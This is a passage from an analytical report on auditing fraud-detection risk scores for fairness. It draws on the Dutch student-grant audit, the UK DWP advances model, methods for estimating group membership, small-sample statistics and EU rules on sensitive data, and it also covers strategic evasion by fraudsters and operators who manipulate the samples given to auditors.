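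For fairness, the lack of random checks matters more than the uncertain total. Researchers could use the IRS data to compare audit rates for honest Black claimants and other honest claimants. DWP's published figures don't allow the same comparison between honest foreign and British nationals. A breakdown of its control group could fill much of this gap.

### Second reviews and bounds

If the dispute is about investigators' decisions, a second review is cheaper than a random audit. An agency can give independent reviewers a sample of old files, with names and the original decisions hidden, and mix in some files of people it cleared. In the outcome-test example, 16 of the 216 people confirmed in group A were innocent, as were 80 of the 280 in group B. Reviewing 100 confirmed cases from each group should turn up about seven mistakes in A and 29 in B, a difference that chance would rarely produce.

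A second review works only if the second reviewers are better placed than the first to judge the case. They may share the same prejudices, and they can learn little from a file that contains only an unanswered letter, so somebody may have to contact the person again. They also won't find wrongdoers whom nobody investigated. Where the label is a matter of judgement, like "investigation-worthy" in Amsterdam or "toxic" in content moderation, a second review measures disagreement but can't always establish who was right.

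An auditor who can't collect new evidence can still calculate how wrong the labels would have to be to overturn a finding. Suppose reviewers confirm all the guilty people and a share e of the innocent ones. If true precision is q, recorded precision is r = q + (1 − q) × e. Rearranging gives

q = (r − e) / (1 − e).

In the outcome-test example, recorded precision is 21.6% in A and 28% in B. True precision would be equal if reviewers made no mistakes in A but wrongly confirmed 8.2% of innocent people in B, or if they wrongly confirmed 2% in A and 10% in B. If they made mistakes at the same rate in both groups, B's true precision would still be higher. Someone who disputes the result therefore has to argue that reviewers' error rates differed between the groups by enough to explain the gap in recorded precision.

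The tax study's main finding doesn't need this kind of check, because the number of people the IRS audited doesn't depend on what the audits found. The explanation for that finding does need it, because it relies on random audits that found more wrongly claimed dependents among Black claimants, and auditors might have been too quick to reject those claims. To account for the whole difference, they would have to have wrongly rejected dependents on 12% to 18% of Black claimants' correct returns and on none of the other claimants' correct returns. That seems high for such thorough audits. A smaller bias is more plausible, since parents who live apart or share the care of a child may struggle to prove where the child slept for most of the year.

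## How can groups be compared when membership is not recorded?

Auditors can ask people which groups they belong to, guess them from names and addresses, link the records to a statistics office's data, or look for clusters of people whom a system treats differently. Linking worked best in an audit of Dutch student grants, where it showed that inspectors had checked students of non-European background far more often than others. But the auditors could not tell whether those students misused the grant more often.

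Operators often have no data on race, religion or disability because they don't need it to pay a benefit or approve a payment. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also restricts the use of "special categories" of data, including ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Age and gender are not special categories, so error rates are easier to audit by age and gender. Keeping sensitive data out of a system makes it harder to discriminate deliberately, but it also hides discrimination through proxies.

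### Asking people

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) could test only one protected characteristic, age, because too few of the claimants its model flagged had answered its optional equality questions. DWP analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people, both overall and among those flagged, have given an answer other than "prefer not to say". It could test age because it calculates age from the date of birth on the claim. It found no direct proxies for the other protected characteristics, and with only age available it couldn't examine combinations such as age and sex.

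The 70% rule is meant to limit non-response bias, which arises when people who answer differ from people who don't, but it removes little of the uncertainty. Suppose 70% of flagged claimants answer and 10% of those report a disability. Disabled people then make up at least 7% of everyone flagged, but the figure could be as high as 37% if everyone who didn't answer is disabled. Flagged claimants may also have unusual reasons for not answering. A fraudster with a false identity has little reason to fill in an optional form, and an honest claimant may fear that the answers will count against them.

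DWP was probably right not to publish figures based on so few answers. But it could contact a random sample of the people who didn't respond and find out how they differ from those who did.

### Guessing from names and addresses

To estimate race in the US tax study, Elzayn and colleagues used a method called Bayesian Improved First Name and Surname Geocoding (BIFSG). It starts with the share of people with a given surname who are Black, then adjusts for the first name and the small census area where the person lives:

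odds of being Black = odds for the surname × (first name's frequency among Black people ÷ its frequency among others) × (share of Black people living in the area ÷ share of others living there).

For example, if 25% of people with a surname are Black, the odds that a person with that surname is Black are 1 to 3. If the person's first name is twice as common among Black people as among others, the odds become 2 to 3. If Black people are also six times as likely as others to live in the person's area, the odds become 4 to 1, or an 80% chance. The multiplication assumes that names and places are unrelated within each race, which is only roughly true.

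Using guesses about group membership directly gives a biased result. Suppose two sets of taxpayers are the same size, and each person has an 80% chance of being Black in the first set and a 20% chance in the second.

| Estimated chance of being Black | Audit rate, Black taxpayers | Audit rate, others | Audit rate, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4% | 2% | 3.6% |
| 20% | 3% | 1% | 1.4% |

The true audit rates are 3.8% for Black taxpayers and 1.2% for others, a gap of 2.6 percentage points. A researcher sees only the first and last columns. The obvious approach counts each person in the first row as 0.8 of a Black taxpayer and 0.2 of another taxpayer, and so on. This gives rates of 3.2% and 1.8%, a gap of only 1.3 points, because each average includes many people from the other group.

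The researcher could instead fit a straight line. The audit rate rises by 2.2 points when the estimated chance rises from 20% to 80%, so it would rise by 3.7 points from 0% to 100%. This estimate of the racial gap is too high, because people in the first row face more audits whatever their race, and the slope includes that difference.

Elzayn and colleagues used the two wrong answers as lower and upper bounds. Write Y for whether someone is audited, B for whether they are Black (each 1 or 0), and b for the estimated chance that they are Black. If the estimates are calibrated, so that 80% of people with a score of 0.8 really are Black, then

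weighted gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

line gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b).

The weighted gap is a lower bound if Black taxpayers are audited more than others with the same estimated chance of being Black. The line gap is an upper bound if, within each race, people with a higher estimated chance are audited more. Both conditions need only hold on average. Elzayn and colleagues matched some of the tax records to self-reported race and found evidence that the conditions held. They estimated that the gap in audit rates was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points.

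Without these conditions, the people audited in the example could all be Black, or none of them could be, so the gap could be anything from −5 to +5 points. The researchers found that an earlier method, which makes no such assumptions, could not establish even which group the tax authority audited more.

The lower bound divided by the upper bound equals Var(b) / Var(B), so the width of the range depends on how well names and addresses predict race. The ratio is 0.36 in the example and about 0.60 in the tax study. Where names and neighbourhoods are more racially mixed, the range could be too wide to be useful. The method is also poorly suited to disability, and some of the people a fraud model flags will have given false names.

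### Linking to a statistics office

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a grant to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023, it used a simple score, based on handwritten rules rather than machine learning, to decide whom to check for falsely claiming to have moved out. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm Using an Unsupervised Bias Detection Tool*, report that DUO scored more than 350,000 students.

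The rules gave higher scores to students who were younger, lived closer to their parents or were in vocational education. A table assigned points for age and distance, sometimes with a small adjustment for the student's age when they moved out. DUO then multiplied the total by 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses, 1.1 for higher vocational courses, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. A 21-year-old living 5 to 10 kilometres from their parents started with 55 points, which became 66 (high risk) on one of the lowest vocational courses and 44 (medium risk) at university.

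Staff went through the students in order of score and chose whom to check, usually with a home visit. In June 2023, journalists reported that students with a migration background were involved in nearly all the court cases over reclaimed grants. DUO had no figures of its own because, according to Algorithm Audit's *Bias analysis indirect discrimination in control process Dutch Executive Agency for Education*, the GDPR had kept it from collecting data on students' origins. The consultancy PwC tried using migration statistics for postcodes, but could conclude only that it was not certain DUO had treated similar cases alike.

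DUO then sent student records to Statistics Netherlands, including citizen service numbers, risk categories and the results of checks. The office matched these to the countries where students and their parents were born and returned tables for 1,401 groups of students, so nobody at DUO needed to learn where any individual came from. To protect privacy, the office rounded the counts to the nearest ten and withheld groups of ten or fewer.

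Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) gives the results. In 2014, 22.0% of the 248,650 grant recipients had a non-European migration background, but they made up 63.2% of the 2,810 students selected for a check. Compared with students of Dutch origin, they were

- 2.0 times as likely to be rated high risk,
- 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a check, and
- 3.0 times as likely to receive a visit that found no misuse.

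The score accounts for only part of this. It disadvantaged these students mainly through education and distance. They made up 63.3% of students on the lowest vocational courses but 13.2% of those at university, and they more often lived near their parents. They also tended to be older, which helped them slightly.

Staff then widened the gap. Among students rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected as those of Dutch origin. Among students rated low risk, they were 1.8 times as likely. Algorithm Audit found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced and said the written instructions could have had this effect, for example by exempting student houses from visits, but it did not investigate the cause. Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection* reports that in 2010, before the score existed,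 staff were already known to select mainly vocational students "with a non-Dutch-sounding last name", so it would be hard to rule out prejudice in later years.

In the 2019 figures, the measured disparity depended on how the group was defined. Students with a non-European background were 3.6 times as likely to be selected, but only 0.9 times as likely to be rated high risk. Many had been born abroad and had parents with no known address, so the score put them in an "unknown risk" category. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European parents were still overrepresented in the high-risk categories, which an auditor who looked only at the combined 0.9 figure would have missed.

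The ratios for 2014 also imply that checks found misuse more often among students with a non-European background. These students were 6.2 times as likely to be selected but only 3.0 times as likely to be visited and cleared. If similar shares of selected students were visited in each group, the share cleared was about half as large for students with a non-European background. An outcome test would therefore suggest that DUO had been lenient towards them. They may have misused the grant more often, or inspectors may have judged them more harshly. Algorithm Audit could not test either explanation, because the random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small and it had no way to check the inspectors' judgements. According to Erasmus Magazine, students won a quarter of the court cases.

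Linking has other limits. The statistics office counted students with immigrant grandparents as Dutch, so the audit could not detect bias against them. The method also needs a population register with the right information, which many countries don't have.

The minister stopped DUO from using the score soon after the journalists' report, and DUO switched to random checks. The government apologised in 2024 for indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group without adequate justification. That October, a court ruled that evidence from the discriminatory checks was invalid. In November, the minister announced €61 million in compensation for more than 10,000 students. PONT Data&Privacy's *DUO discriminated with risk score fraud approach* (2024) reports that DUO had never evaluated how well the score worked.

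### Looking for clusters

Holstege and colleagues wanted to know whether an auditor could have noticed the problem without any data on origin. They used a method that groups people by their characteristics and looks for groups the system treats differently:

1. Put all the students in one cluster.
2. Pick the cluster in which the outcome, here a high-risk rating, varies most.
3. Split it in two, so that students with similar education, age and distance stay together.
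4. Keep the split if both parts are large enough and at least one has as high a rate of high-risk ratings as the original cluster, or higher.
5. Repeat until no acceptable splits remain.

Because the method searches for differences, it will find some by chance. The researchers therefore formed the clusters using 80% of the data and tested them on the other 20%, assigning each student to the most similar cluster. They used a chi-square test to compare the number of high-risk ratings in each cluster with the number expected if cluster membership made no difference. They applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with three clusters the threshold for each test is about 1.7%.

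The method found three clusters among the 214,599 students with a known risk category in 2014.

| Cluster | Share of students | Rated high risk | Estimated share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 26% | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly higher professional education | 57% | 19% | 17% |
| Mostly vocational, living closer to their parents | 16% | 50% | 41% |

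In the test data, the third cluster had 6,914 students. About 1,360 of them would have been rated high risk if the rate were the same in every cluster, but about 3,420 were.

This result is less impressive than it looks because the clusters used the same three characteristics as the score, so the method mostly rediscovered DUO's rules. Almost any useful risk score will produce clusters with very different flag rates, so a significant difference between them doesn't indicate discrimination. The method also depended on Statistics Netherlands for the last column of the table. Without it, an auditor would have learned that DUO was suspicious of vocational students living near home, but would have had to guess which groups those students belonged to.

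The third cluster also missed about two thirds of the scored students with a non-European background. The analysis left out 34,050 students of unknown risk, and it covered only the score, not the manual selection that made the disparity much worse. It also could not compare errors, because DUO had investigated only 3,179 students. Holstege and colleagues present the tool as a starting point for experts, which seems right. The tool would be more useful for a complicated model whose rules nobody can read.

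### When the numbers are too small

Even with perfect data on group membership, an audit may find too few cases to compare groups. If 0.5% of unflagged people are committing fraud, an agency that checks 2,000 of them at random should find about 10 cases. If two groups make up 80% and 20% of the population, about eight of those cases would be in the larger group and two in the smaller.

Two cases are far too few to estimate a miss rate. The agency would have about a 13% chance of finding none in the smaller group and a 14% chance of finding four or more. If the tool's true miss rate for that group were 50%, the agency would estimate it at 0% after finding no cases and at 67% after finding four. To have a good chance of telling a 0.5% rate of undetected fraud from a 1% rate, the agency would need to check about 4,700 people in each group. If it didn't know who belonged to which group, it couldn't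 choose equal numbers from each, and would need roughly 12,000 to 17,000 checks in total.

Flag rates are easier to compare because every member of a group counts, but many audits still apply a fixed cutoff regardless of group size. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, propose a statistical test instead. For large groups, they calculate a 95% confidence interval:

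difference in flag rates ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂],

where p is a group's flag rate and n is its size. If a tool flags 7% of a group of 1,000 and 5% of the other 20,000 people, the difference is between 0.4 and 3.6 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the group has only 500 members, the interval runs from −0.3 to 4.3 points, and the same 2-point difference could be chance.

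The formula is unreliable when either group has fewer than 30 flagged people or fewer than 30 unflagged people. In those cases, Ferrara and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They simulate many pairs of flag rates that fit the data and take the middle 95% of the differences between the two rates.

Some groups are too small for any result to be statistically significant. If a system makes an unfavourable decision about 90% of people, a group needs at least 35 members to show that it is worse off, even if all of them get that decision. Security tools usually flag few people, which makes it hard to show that a small group is flagged less often than others. If a tool flags 10% of people, a group needs at least 35 members to show this, even if none of them are flagged. At a flag rate of 1%, it needs about 370.

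Testing many groups makes false findings more likely. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance of at least one false finding even if the system treats every group alike. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected proportion of false findings among the groups reported as unfairly treated. This procedure is less strict than the Bonferroni correction, so it misses fewer real disparities. The paper's method also does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution.

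However, Tang and colleagues would issue a "certificate of fairness" whenever the confidence interval includes zero. This makes a certificate easier to get when the data are poor. A system would qualify in the case of the group of 500, although that group's flag rate could plausibly be almost twice everyone else's. It would be better to certify a system only if the whole interval falls within a tolerance set in advance.

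### What EU law allows

EU law now lets more organisations use sensitive data for these tests. The AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk systems, the organisations that develop them, to use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision with Article 4a, which extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use such systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI systems. The changes took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

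The use has to be strictly necessary. For the newly covered organisations, the bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. Everyone has to meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use and applies strong security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
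- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- It does not transfer the data to other parties or let them access it.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions seem to favour the Dutch approach, in which auditors received only group totals. If those totals are enough, an organisation may struggle to show that it needs sensitive data on individuals. The ban on access by other parties could also make it hard to give an outside auditor the full records.

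Article 4a permits testing but does not require it for the newly covered organisations. A bank could use data on ethnicity to test a fraud model that falls outside the high-risk rules, but it could also choose not to test. The article might not apply to a score with rules written by hand, like DUO's, because such a score may not count as AI under the Act.

The GDPR also still applies. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies advised keeping the permission narrow and subject to strong safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still in the legislative process.

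## What changes when the people being scored try to evade detection?

Some fairness measures become misleading, and audit results go out of date sooner. A fairness audit usually assumes that people's recorded details are true, that people don't change their behaviour in response to the model, that findings from past cases will hold for new ones, and that the operator can publish its methods. Fraudsters lie about their details and change the lie when it stops working, so an audit of a fraud tool can't rely on the first three assumptions. The assumption about publication partly holds, because an operator has good reasons to hide how its model works but weaker reasons to hide how often the model is wrong about each group.

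### False declarations

DWP attributes the disparities in its model for benefit advances to fraudsters misrepresenting their circumstances. It argues that more flags and more confirmed fraud in a group therefore don't mean that the group's members are more likely to commit fraud.

Suppose an agency receives requests from 80,000 UK nationals and 20,000 foreign nationals, and 1% of the requests from each group are fraudulent. Now suppose half of the 800 British fraudsters claim to be foreign.

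| | Declared UK nationals | Declared foreign nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 79,200 | 19,800 |
| Fraudulent | 400 | 600 |
| Recorded fraud rate | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Fraud now looks almost six times as common among foreign nationals, although the true rates are equal. If a model has the same precision and catch rate for both declared groups, Chouldechova's identity implies it will wrongly flag honest foreign nationals six times as often as honest UK nationals.

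False declarations of group membership distort flag rates, precision, miss rates and recorded base rates, which all include impostors in the group they claim to belong to. They distort the false positive rate less, because it covers only honest people, who have presumably declared their group truthfully. An auditor who suspects false declarations should therefore give the false positive rate the most weight.

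DWP's ratios imply that the model found about 2.2 times (2.27 × 0.97) as much fraud per request among non-UK nationals as among UK nationals. This gap could appear even if the true fraud rates were equal, provided enough British fraudsters posed as foreign. How many would have to do so depends on the share of requests that come from non-UK nationals, which DWP doesn't publish. If that share is a fifth, and the model catches the same proportion of fraud in both groups, the figure is about 19% of British fraudsters.

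Fraudsters who lie about their nationality could create a false difference between nationalities. The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026), a ruling on DWP's secrecy, describes seven benefit fraudsters who worked as a group and used stolen and hijacked identities, which would come with the real owners' nationalities. But the assessment doesn't estimate how many fraudsters lie about their nationality, and foreign fraudsters may also pose as British, which would hide a real difference. DWP could start to settle this by having staff record, whenever they decline a request, whether the declared nationality was false.

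The argument doesn't explain the result for people aged 55 to 65. If fraudsters were posing as older people, flags on that age group should be correct more often, but they were correct much less often than flags on people aged 35 to 44. Perhaps fraudsters posed as older people in the years the training data covers and have since stopped, but the model still flags older people because of it. This is a guess, but DWP could check it against its old cases.

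Even where the argument is right, it doesn't lessen the burden on honest people. An honest foreign national waits just as long for a payment whether the model learned to flag foreign nationals from real ones or from impostors. If anything, that person has a stronger complaint when impostors are to blame.

### Exploited leniency

An agency that tries to help a wrongly suspected group can give fraudsters a reason to claim they belong to it. Suppose 100 fraudsters each face an 80% chance of detection, so the agency catches 80. The agency then finds that it has been flagging too many honest people with a certain profile, so it raises the threshold for anyone who declares that profile. This lowers the chance of catching a fraudster who declares it to 50%.

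None of the 100 fraudsters has used the profile before, so in a test on past cases, the agency would flag fewer honest people and still catch 80 fraudsters. But once fraudsters discover the change, 60 of them switch to the profile. The agency then catches 32 of the 40 who didn't switch and 30 of the 60 who did, or 62 in total.

The change may also hurt the people it was meant to help. The agency now has 30 confirmed fraud cases in a group that previously had none. If it retrains the model on them, the model may learn to treat the profile as suspicious again.

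Fraudsters will fake an attribute to get more lenient treatment only if they gain more money than they spend. Cutting the chance of detection from 80% to 50% adds 30 percentage points to the chance of being paid, which is worth £210 on a £700 advance. Ticking a different box on a form costs nothing, but defeating a check against official records might cost more than £210, in which case few would bother. Leniency is therefore much safer from exploitation when it is tied to an attribute that is hard to fake. That difficulty depends largely on the operator's checks. Anyone can type a false date of birth, but changing one in a passport database is difficult. However, a thief who steals a whole identity gets a genuine date of birth with it.

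Recent theoretical work tries to account for such responses in advance. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (2026) measures a model's accuracy on the details people submit after they have reacted to it, and lets the reaction differ by group because a fairness rule may affect groups differently. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) considers individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. This gives people a reason to copy someone the model has already accepted, and a fraudster who knows what a successful claim looks like could do the same.

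### When honest people pay to look safe

Honest people respond to models too. They may collect extra documents, keep a phone contract they can barely afford or avoid activity that looks odd. The theory of strategic classification studies how people spend effort or money to change their details and get a better decision. In *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018) let the effort or money needed differ between groups. In their model, the operator publishes a rule, which must be the same for everyone, and each person then decides whether meeting it is worthwhile.

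For example, a bank gives applicants a safety score from 0 to 1. Without manipulation, every honest applicant would score at least 0.5 and every fraudster would score below 0.5. People in group A can afford to raise their scores by up to 0.3, and people in group B, who are poorer, by up to 0.1.

| Score required | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Accepts fraudsters with true scores from 0.3 to 0.5 | None |
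| 0.7 | Accepts fraudsters from 0.4 to 0.5 | Rejects honest people from 0.5 to 0.6 |
| 0.8 | None | Rejects honest people from 0.5 to 0.7 |

No threshold is right for both groups, so the bank's mistakes will favour group A, harm group B, or do both. Hu and colleagues prove more generally that an operator can't avoid errors that reinforce the inequality, even when it knows both groups' costs.

Subsidising the poorer group can leave applicants in both groups worse off. Suppose the bank starts with a threshold of 0.6 because it most wants to avoid rejecting honest people. It then pays part of group B's costs, so that people in B can also raise their scores by 0.3. A threshold of 0.8 now separates honest people from fraudsters perfectly, so the bank adopts it. An honest person in B with a true score of 0.6 used to pass without doing anything, and now has to spend two thirds of what acceptance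 is worth to them. Honest people in A with scores below 0.8 also pay more. The bank gains, but no applicant does. Hu and colleagues found that in many such cases everyone, including the operator, would have preferred that nobody could manipulate their details.

They also describe related work by Milli and colleagues, presented at the same conference in 2019, on the "social burden" of a classifier, meaning what people spend to meet its standard. In that model, an institution has to trade accuracy against social burden, and strict thresholds burden the disadvantaged group more.

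Professional fraudsters may manipulate their scores most cheaply, because they can spread the cost of a convincing profile over many claims, while an honest applicant needs to make only one. If an operator responds by demanding more proof, the honest people most likely to fail are those with few documents, like the customers in Fortaleza with prepaid phones and misspelled names. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody seems to have measured the effect in a working fraud tool.

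Later work distinguishes manipulation from real improvement. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) assumes that improvement takes more effort but is more likely to succeed. Suppose cheating on a test takes effort worth 0.2 and raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5, for a net gain of 0.3. Studying takes effort worth 0.4 and raises the chance by 0.8, for a net gain of 0.4, so a sensible candidate studies. If the institution lowers the pass mark for the candidate's group, cheating might raise the chance by 0.75 and studying by 0.85. The net gains are then 0.55 for cheating and 0.45 for studying, so the candidate cheats.

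Using partly artificial credit-score data, Alhanouti and Naghizadeh found that fairness rules could reduce a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve in this way. An institution that anticipated people's responses could meet the same rules without weakening that incentive. The finding is more relevant to loans than to fraud, because a fraudster can improve by becoming honest but an honest claimant can only supply more evidence.

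Another proposal is to make decisions partly random. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, prove that fixed thresholds violate individual fairness when people can adjust their details, because two almost identical people can end up on opposite sides of the threshold. A randomised rule can avoid this by raising the chance of acceptance gradually. In their experiments, it reduced unfairness and improved the trade-off with accuracy.

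Randomness is less effective against fraudsters who can try again. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of getting through, a fraudster who tries three times has an 87.5% chance of succeeding at least once. The First-tier Tribunal heard of five criminals who made false benefit claims totalling £53.9 million, resubmitting rejected claims until officials granted them. An operator could keep the same random draw for each person, but a fraudster could get a new draw by using a new false identity.

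### How quickly results go out of date

When DWP published its fairness assessment in July 2025, the oldest requests in it were 15 months old. According to its transparency record, DWP retrains the model if performance drops significantly or a fairness assessment finds disparities. An unfavourable assessment should therefore lead DWP to replace the model that was assessed.

More frequent audits would help, and UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that DWP was carrying out fairness analysis weekly. But a week's data may contain too few people from a small group for a reliable result. Pooling several years of data solves this only if the model and the fraudsters' methods have stayed much the same. Otherwise the pooled figure averages different situations and may describe none of them well. Bias can also change for reasons other than evasion. In Amsterdam's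 welfare model, it reversed when the city moved from past cases to live ones, with no sign that applicants had adapted.

### Does secrecy help?

Tech Monitor reported that DWP had redacted audit findings on age, disability and nationality because officials thought fraudsters could use them to manipulate the system. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee then criticised the department, which promised to publish its analysis of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The 2025 assessment gave results by age and nationality. Either the risk was smaller than officials had claimed, or they decided that accountability was worth it.

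A table of flag rates carries some risk because it shows fraudsters which kinds of claimant attract less suspicion, but not why. A group may have a low flag rate because of details that a fraudster can't see or copy, so claiming to belong to it might not help.

In its December 2025 transparency record, DWP still withholds the contents of 17 fields, citing only the freedom of information exemption for preventing crime. These fields include the model's name and architecture, how often DWP uses it, the datasets, the amount of data, and whether the data are complete and representative. As DWP explained in a case before the Information Commissioner's Office, official guidance generally lets departments withhold anything that would be exempt from a freedom of information request.

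Some of these omissions are easier to defend than others. A description of the datasets might help someone work out what the model looks for. The number of training records seems unlikely to help a fraudster, but an auditor would want it when checking whether the data were representative. Big Brother Watch complains that DWP has withheld even the programming languages it uses, and now refuses to release some kinds of information it used to disclose.

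The authorities have mostly sided with DWP. The Information Commissioner's Office ruled in *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024) that DWP could withhold the remaining details of its anti-fraud models. In March 2026, the tribunal dismissed an appeal by Jake Hurfurt of Big Brother Watch, who had asked for the data protection assessments of DWP's profiling and machine-learning tools. It reasoned that criminals change their behaviour when they learn where the checks are, much as a thief avoids areas covered by cameras.

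There was little public evidence for this. DWP presented two large fraud cases, and the First-tier Tribunal noted no suggestion in either that the criminals had used DWP's data or knowledge of how it processed data. One DWP witness didn't know whether criminals had ever exploited unpublished information about its systems. The tribunal gave no significant weight to DWP's own opinion. But it also heard evidence in private, so the full case may have been stronger.

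During the hearing, DWP released risk scores and other text it had withheld for two years. Most of the document on the advances model is now public. The tribunal found that most of the remaining redactions had nothing to do with bias, so the public would probably have learned little about unequal errors if Hurfurt had won.

Secrecy also works least well against the most capable fraudsters, because a gang that submits hundreds of claims can learn from the results what gets through, while an honest claimant sees only one decision. The direct savings at stake are also modest. If publishing everything made the advances model useless, the direct loss would be under £1.7 million a year, based on the savings DWP reported to Parliament. The total loss could be higher if publication also weakened deterrence or exposed similar tools.

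The risk of evasion is a reason to keep thresholds and exact inputs from the public, but not from all outside examiners. It gives little reason to hide error rates by group, sample sizes or the method used to check labels.

### What a regulator learned from classified data

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA) closed its inquiry into the advances model after classified information from DWP satisfied it that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor. DWP shared some of this information during a site visit. The IMA also used DWP's fairness assessment and transparency record, and reports by the National Audit Office and the data protection regulator.

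A model that doesn't use nationality can still flag foreign nationals more often. Suppose it uses whether someone recently opened their first British bank account. This input is invented because DWP doesn't disclose the real ones. The model flags 10% of people with a new account and 2% of everyone else. If 65% of foreign nationals and 15% of UK nationals have a new account, it flags 7.2% of foreign nationals and 3.2% of UK nationals, a ratio of 2.25. DWP measured a ratio of 2.27. Dutch student-grant inspectors had a similar problem with a score that used education and distance from home but not origin.

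The IMA's finding and DWP's figures are therefore compatible. If nationality isn't an input, the disparity must come from other inputs that differ between the groups. "Or similar" may mean that the IMA also ruled out some close proxies, such as country of birth, but a combination of ordinary details can be just as informative about nationality. Comparing error rates is the way to check for this. The IMA's public summary mentions data that DWP shared, but no tests that the IMA designed or ran itself.

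The tribunal's reasoning had the same gap. It answered Hurfurt's concern about bias by pointing out that DWP doesn't process data by reference to protected characteristics.

### Testing a model without publishing it

Full publication and complete secrecy aren't the only options. Agencies, regulators and courts have already used several arrangements in between.

| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness |
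|---|---|---|
| Outsiders write tests and the agency runs them on its own data | Amsterdam's welfare model | The agency could run them incorrectly or on selected data |
| A regulator inspects confidential material | The IMA and DWP | The public can't check the conclusion |
| Judges read withheld documents in private | Hurfurt's appeal | It took almost four years from request to decision |
| A statistics office links records and returns group totals | Dutch student grants | It still depends on the agency's labels |

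The Amsterdam arrangement seems the most promising for fraud tools. Outsiders choose the questions, and the agency can publish the answers without releasing personal records or the exact rules. A regulator with access to the full data could rerun some of the tests to check the results. The IMA already had confidential access, so it could have asked DWP for the false positive rates among honest European and British claimants and published only their ratio.

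### Audits that operators manipulate

The operator may also try to deceive the auditor. Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, study an organisation that has an unfair model and chooses which records to give the auditor. By including more of some cases and fewer of others, it can make the model appear fair while keeping the sample similar to the full data. They compare this to the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars detected an emissions test and temporarily emitted less.

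Their audits use the disparate impact ratio, which divides the lower of two groups' rates for a given decision by the higher. Some rules require a ratio of at least 0.8. If a tool flags 10% of group A and 20% of group B, the ratio is 0.5. A sample in which it flagged 10% of A and 12.5% of B would have a ratio of 0.8 and pass.

To check a submitted sample, a supervisor with access to all the records can draw many random samples of the same size and measure how far each one differs from the full data. If the submitted sample differs from the full data more than about 95% of the random ones do, it probably wasn't chosen at random. Lafargue and colleagues tested several ways of measuring the difference. Some compare the decisions within each group, and others compare the whole distribution of the data.

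A larger sample makes it easier to tell a real shortfall in flags from chance. In a random sample of 1,000 people from group B, the tool should have flagged about 200, with a standard deviation of about 13. A count of only 125 is almost six standard deviations too low, so chance is not a credible explanation. In a sample of 100 people, the expected number is 20 and the standard deviation is 4. A count of 13 is less than two standard deviations too low, so the supervisor couldn't rule out chance.

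It is safer for the auditor, rather than the agency, to draw the sample. The auditor also needs proof that the list of records is complete, and could get it by comparing the list with payment records or with totals the agency reported before it knew about the audit. Even a complete list won't reveal a model that behaves differently when tested, so the auditor should examine decisions the agency has already made about real people.

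## What happens to people who are wrongly flagged?

People who are wrongly flagged may wait an extra day for their money or lose their income for years, depending mostly on what the operator does after the flag. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority stopped payments, refused to explain what proof was missing, and reclaimed tens of thousands of euros from parents who had made small mistakes or none. The government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims by the end of 2025 and was still settling their claims in late 2026.

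### From flag to harm

The first harm is usually delay. An honest British claimant whose request for a benefit advance is flagged typically waits one day longer, but Sweden's agency withheld payments while it investigated. The operator then demands proof, which is harder to provide for someone paid in cash than for someone with a payslip. If the proof doesn't satisfy the operator, it may refuse the payment, freeze the account or reclaim benefits the person has already spent, leaving them in debt. A platform may close the person's account, and an employer may dismiss them.

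The outcome then goes on file and can lead to another flag. The Dutch tax authority kept a register of fraud signals, called FSV, on about 270,000 people until 2020. If an entry like that raises someone's chance of a check from 5% to 20% a year, they can expect a check every five years on average instead of every twenty.

A simple measure of the harm to innocent people is

expected harm = chance of a wrongful flag × chance of adverse action after it × loss if that happens.

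Suppose a benefit agency's model has the same false positive rate in two groups. People in group A have savings and know someone who can help them answer an official letter. People in group B have neither, so they more often fail to clear themselves, and a missed payment leaves them with rent arrears and fees.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that a wrongly flagged person loses the payment | 10% | 30% |
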